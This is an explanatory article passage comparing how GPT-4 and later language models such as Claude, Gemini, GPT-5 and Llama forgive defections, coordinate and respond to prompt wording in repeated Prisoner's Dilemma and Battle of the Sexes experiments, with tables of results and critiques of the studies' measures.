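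In *AI Meets Game Theory*, a press release from the researchers' institute, Helmholtz Munich, Akata said that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". Nobody played against a real person, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have recognised one. It compares two versions of GPT-4, and although participants took the SCoT version for human more often, that doesn't show it was as convincing as a human player.

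The researchers used only SCoT with people because they considered it their most reliable way of changing GPT-4's behaviour. Telling GPT-4 that the other player can make mistakes had led it to forgive the defect-once partner, but the researchers did not test whether this prompt would also make it more forgiving towards people, who really do make mistakes.

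## Do later models forgive and coordinate?

Some later models would probably return to cooperation where GPT-4 did not, but others seem just as unforgiving, and a small change in the prompt can make a forgiving model unforgiving or the reverse. There is less evidence on turn-taking, because researchers have mostly measured how often later models choose the same option in the Battle of the Sexes, not whether they alternate.

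### Five models' replies to each outcome

Many situations never come up in a match. For example, GPT-4 never defected against partners that always cooperated, so those matches don't show how it responds to a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by describing every possible previous round to a model and asking for its next move. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

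In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0. In the prompt, the researchers called the options L and R, mentioned "several rounds" without giving a number, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They presented each of five situations to each model 50 times. The table shows how many times the model cooperated.

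| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

GPT-4o's replies exactly match grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's replies differ from tit-for-tat only in the last row, where Claude goes back to cooperating after mutual defection instead of continuing to defect. Game theorists call Claude's strategy Forgiver.

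### Applying the replies to the defect-once partner

Pal and colleagues didn't use the defect-once partner, but we can predict from their table what would happen. If a model cooperates in round 1, only its partner defects, so the third row gives the model's reply in round 2. If the model retaliates, the partner still cooperates, so the fourth row gives the model's reply in round 3. The fourth row applies until the model cooperates, and from then on both players cooperate.

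Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore defect once, in round 2, and cooperate again in round 3. Text-davinci-003 had also retaliated only once. GPT-4o, like GPT-4, would never cooperate again.

Llama 3.3 70B would be cooperating by round 3 about 98% of the time. GPT-5 would have a 54% chance of returning to cooperation in each round from round 3 on, so it would usually defect once or twice before doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have only a 2% chance per round, so if it had cooperated in round 1, it would still be defecting at the end of about 85% of ten-round games.

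These inferences should be treated with care for several reasons. Mutual defection earned a third as much as mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' game but five-eighths as much in the original study, so a long run of defection lowered scores proportionally less in the original. The models in the original study were also told that the game had ten rounds.

The bigger problem is that the prompt showed only one earlier round. If the model defected in that round while its partner cooperated, the prompt doesn't show whether the model was retaliating or taking advantage. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues showed the last two rounds, which is enough to recreate what a model would be shown in round 3 against the defect-once partner. The table again gives the number of times out of 50 that each model cooperated.

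| Last two rounds | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner defected, then only the model | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the model defected, both times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The predictions for round 3 hold up well, but the prediction that GPT-5 would have another even chance of returning to cooperation in each later round does not. GPT-5 cooperated in only 1 of 50 trials after exploiting its partner twice in a row, so if it failed to return to cooperation in round 3, it might well never do so. This is uncertain, because by round 4 the two rounds visible to the model no longer include the partner's original defection. A model that could see the whole game might answer differently.

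### How easily the replies change

Pal and colleagues also added a sentence stating the probability that the game would end after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 still returned to cooperation every time after exploiting its partner. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 49 of 50 trials when the prompt mentioned no probability, but in none when the stated probability was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. GPT-5 returned to cooperation in 43 trials when the probability was 1% and in 9 when it was 50%, which makes sense because a player has less future cooperation to protect when the game is likely to end sooner.

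Pal and colleagues point out a contrast with the original study's supplementary tests, where GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a small chance of the game ending. GPT-4o opened with cooperation in all 50 trials at every probability.

Instructions about goals had a still larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4, otherwise the most reliably forgiving of the five models, defected in every trial of all five situations when the prompt included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points". GPT-4o had been the least forgiving. When its prompt included "Think about fair outcomes", it still usually retaliated after the defect-once partner's defection, but it returned to cooperation in round 3 in all 50 trials. GPT-4 had responded in a similar way when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes.

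Forgiving the defect-once partner is also easier than restoring cooperation with a partner that retaliates. Suppose two players both use Claude Sonnet 4's replies from the one-round experiment, and one of them defects by accident. In the next round, the victim retaliates while the other player goes back to cooperating. The roles then reverse, and the two keep taking turns exploiting each other. The replies from the two-round experiment don't lead back to lasting mutual cooperation either.

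### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues then had the five models play actual ten-round games, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model against itself. The prompts now contained the full history. When the researchers told the models the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When they told them it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 ever defected, and only in round 10.

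No model saw a defection before the final round, so these games can't show which models forgive. They do give evidence on whether later models plan for the end of a game, which GPT-4 did not. GPT-5, which the researchers ran at high reasoning effort, defected in the final round against each of the other four models, scoring 32 points to their 27. Defecting only in the final round is the best reply to a grim-trigger player, so stopping the backward induction after one step worked well for GPT-5. Against itself, it scored 28 instead of the 30 available from full cooperation, because both copies defected in the final round.

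The other four gave up 2 points by cooperating in round 10. This is odd for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because both defected in all 50 trials of a separate one-round game, and the last round of a known ten-round game has the same incentives. They evidently defect when a game is described as having one round but don't treat the last of ten rounds the same way.

### Cooperation across 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Affonso tested many more models than Akata and colleagues did, but based the prompts on theirs. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. Affonso set the temperature to 1, so choices could vary between repetitions, and the models could write text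 while deciding.

Average cooperation across ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The games included four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three games in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, although Affonso's overview figure labels the averages as Prisoner's Dilemma rates.

The two models also faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was in a group of 16 mostly smaller models that played one another, themselves and programmed players, with five trials for each combination of opponent and game. Claude Opus 4.6 was among nine frontier models that played only programmed players, with one trial for each combination. A player that answers defection with defection will cooperate less when many of its opponents defect, so the different opponents may explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only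 2.1% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

The same problem affects a comparison among Anthropic's models. The four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models, but all four larger models were in the frontier group and both Haiku versions were in the other group.

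Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, but it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6's rate barely changed, going from 55.6% to 56.9%. Affonso reads this as a sign that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction to these choices.

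### Two meanings of "forgiveness"

Affonso measured forgiveness as how often a model cooperated right after its partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. Affonso concludes that the Claude model plays close to tit-for-tat, and that Gemini 3 Flash is a "grudge-holder" whose play resembles grim trigger.

This measure can't distinguish the two strategies. A tit-for-tat player always defects right after a defection, so it scores zero, and so does a grim-trigger player. They differ only in what they do once the partner has gone back to cooperating, as a match with the defect-once partner shows:

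| Player | Cooperates in round 2, right after the defection | Cooperates in rounds 3 to 10, after the partner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No | 8 of 8 rounds |
| Grim trigger | No | 0 of 8 rounds |

The criticism of GPT-4 concerned the right-hand column. Affonso's measure corresponds to the middle column and is closer to what Fudenberg and colleagues called leniency in their experiment with people. So a model could score zero on Affonso's measure and still forgive every partner that went back to cooperating.

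Affonso also reports that after a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 83.6%. But these rates combine partners that had never defected with partners that had defected and then returned to cooperating, and a grim-trigger player would cooperate only with the first group. Claude's higher rate is some evidence that it does go back to cooperating, because several of the programmed players defect early and may cooperate later, when a grim-trigger player would still defect. Counting only the rounds in which a partner had defected earlier but cooperated in the previous round would give a much clearer answer.

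The labels for the frontier models also rest on very few observations. Claude Opus 4.6's 4.5% is about 8 of 179 rounds, and the 2.8% that makes Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder is about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, which meets Affonso's written definition of a grudge-holder, but the results table groups it with Claude.

### Opposite findings for one model

Pal and colleagues and Affonso both tested Llama 3.3 70B and found nearly opposite behavior. In Pal and colleagues' main experiment, the model cooperated in 99 of 100 trials in which its partner had just cooperated. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its partner defected. Affonso notes that this pattern matches no known strategy.

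The stated number of rounds probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Llama cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, which had a known end. The studies also differed in many other ways. Affonso's rates pool ten games, and Affonso's prompts used new letters for the options in each trial and shuffled their order in each round. Pal and colleagues kept the same two letters, set the temperature to 0 and allowed only a one-letter answer. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause is unclear, and a statement such as "Llama 3.3 is forgiving" describes the model only under one set-up.

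### Matching and taking turns

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs as the original study. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same option as its partner almost every time, an OpenAI model (listed as GPT-4 but called GPT-4o in the results) did so moderately often, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B did so less often. These averages include players prompted to be selfish, an instruction that sharply reduced coordination, and they don't show whether the players that matched were taking turns.

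Affonso found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across the 25 models, a much narrower spread than for cooperation. The programmed opponents included an alternating partner like the one GPT-4 had failed to follow, but the published rates combine six games. One is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so a higher rate there doesn't indicate better play. It remains unclear whether the newer models would take turns without a prompt like social chain-of-thought.

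### The effect of wording

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much a prompt's wording can change the result of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same persona in different formats. Cooperation was 98.2% with one format and 23.0% with another. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), describes the persona as a strategic player that aims to maximise its payoff, and the two formats as a paragraph of prose and a descriptive bullet list.

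The largest difference between persona formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. For GPT-5.2, changing the persona from prose to bullets had a much smaller effect against programmed opponents, averaging 27.1 points. When both players are language models, a defection by one can lead the other to defect, and a small difference in the opening rounds can grow.

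The main experiments of Pal and colleagues and of Affonso used no personas, so these figures can't be used directly as error margins for their results. Describing the game differently, for example as a moral or risky choice, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3.3. Affonso also planned to test cover stories, goals and personalities, but did not do so at scale. Akata and colleagues replayed GPT-4's match with the defect-once partner under many wordings, so in that respect their finding about GPT-4 is better supported than most of what later studies report about newer models.
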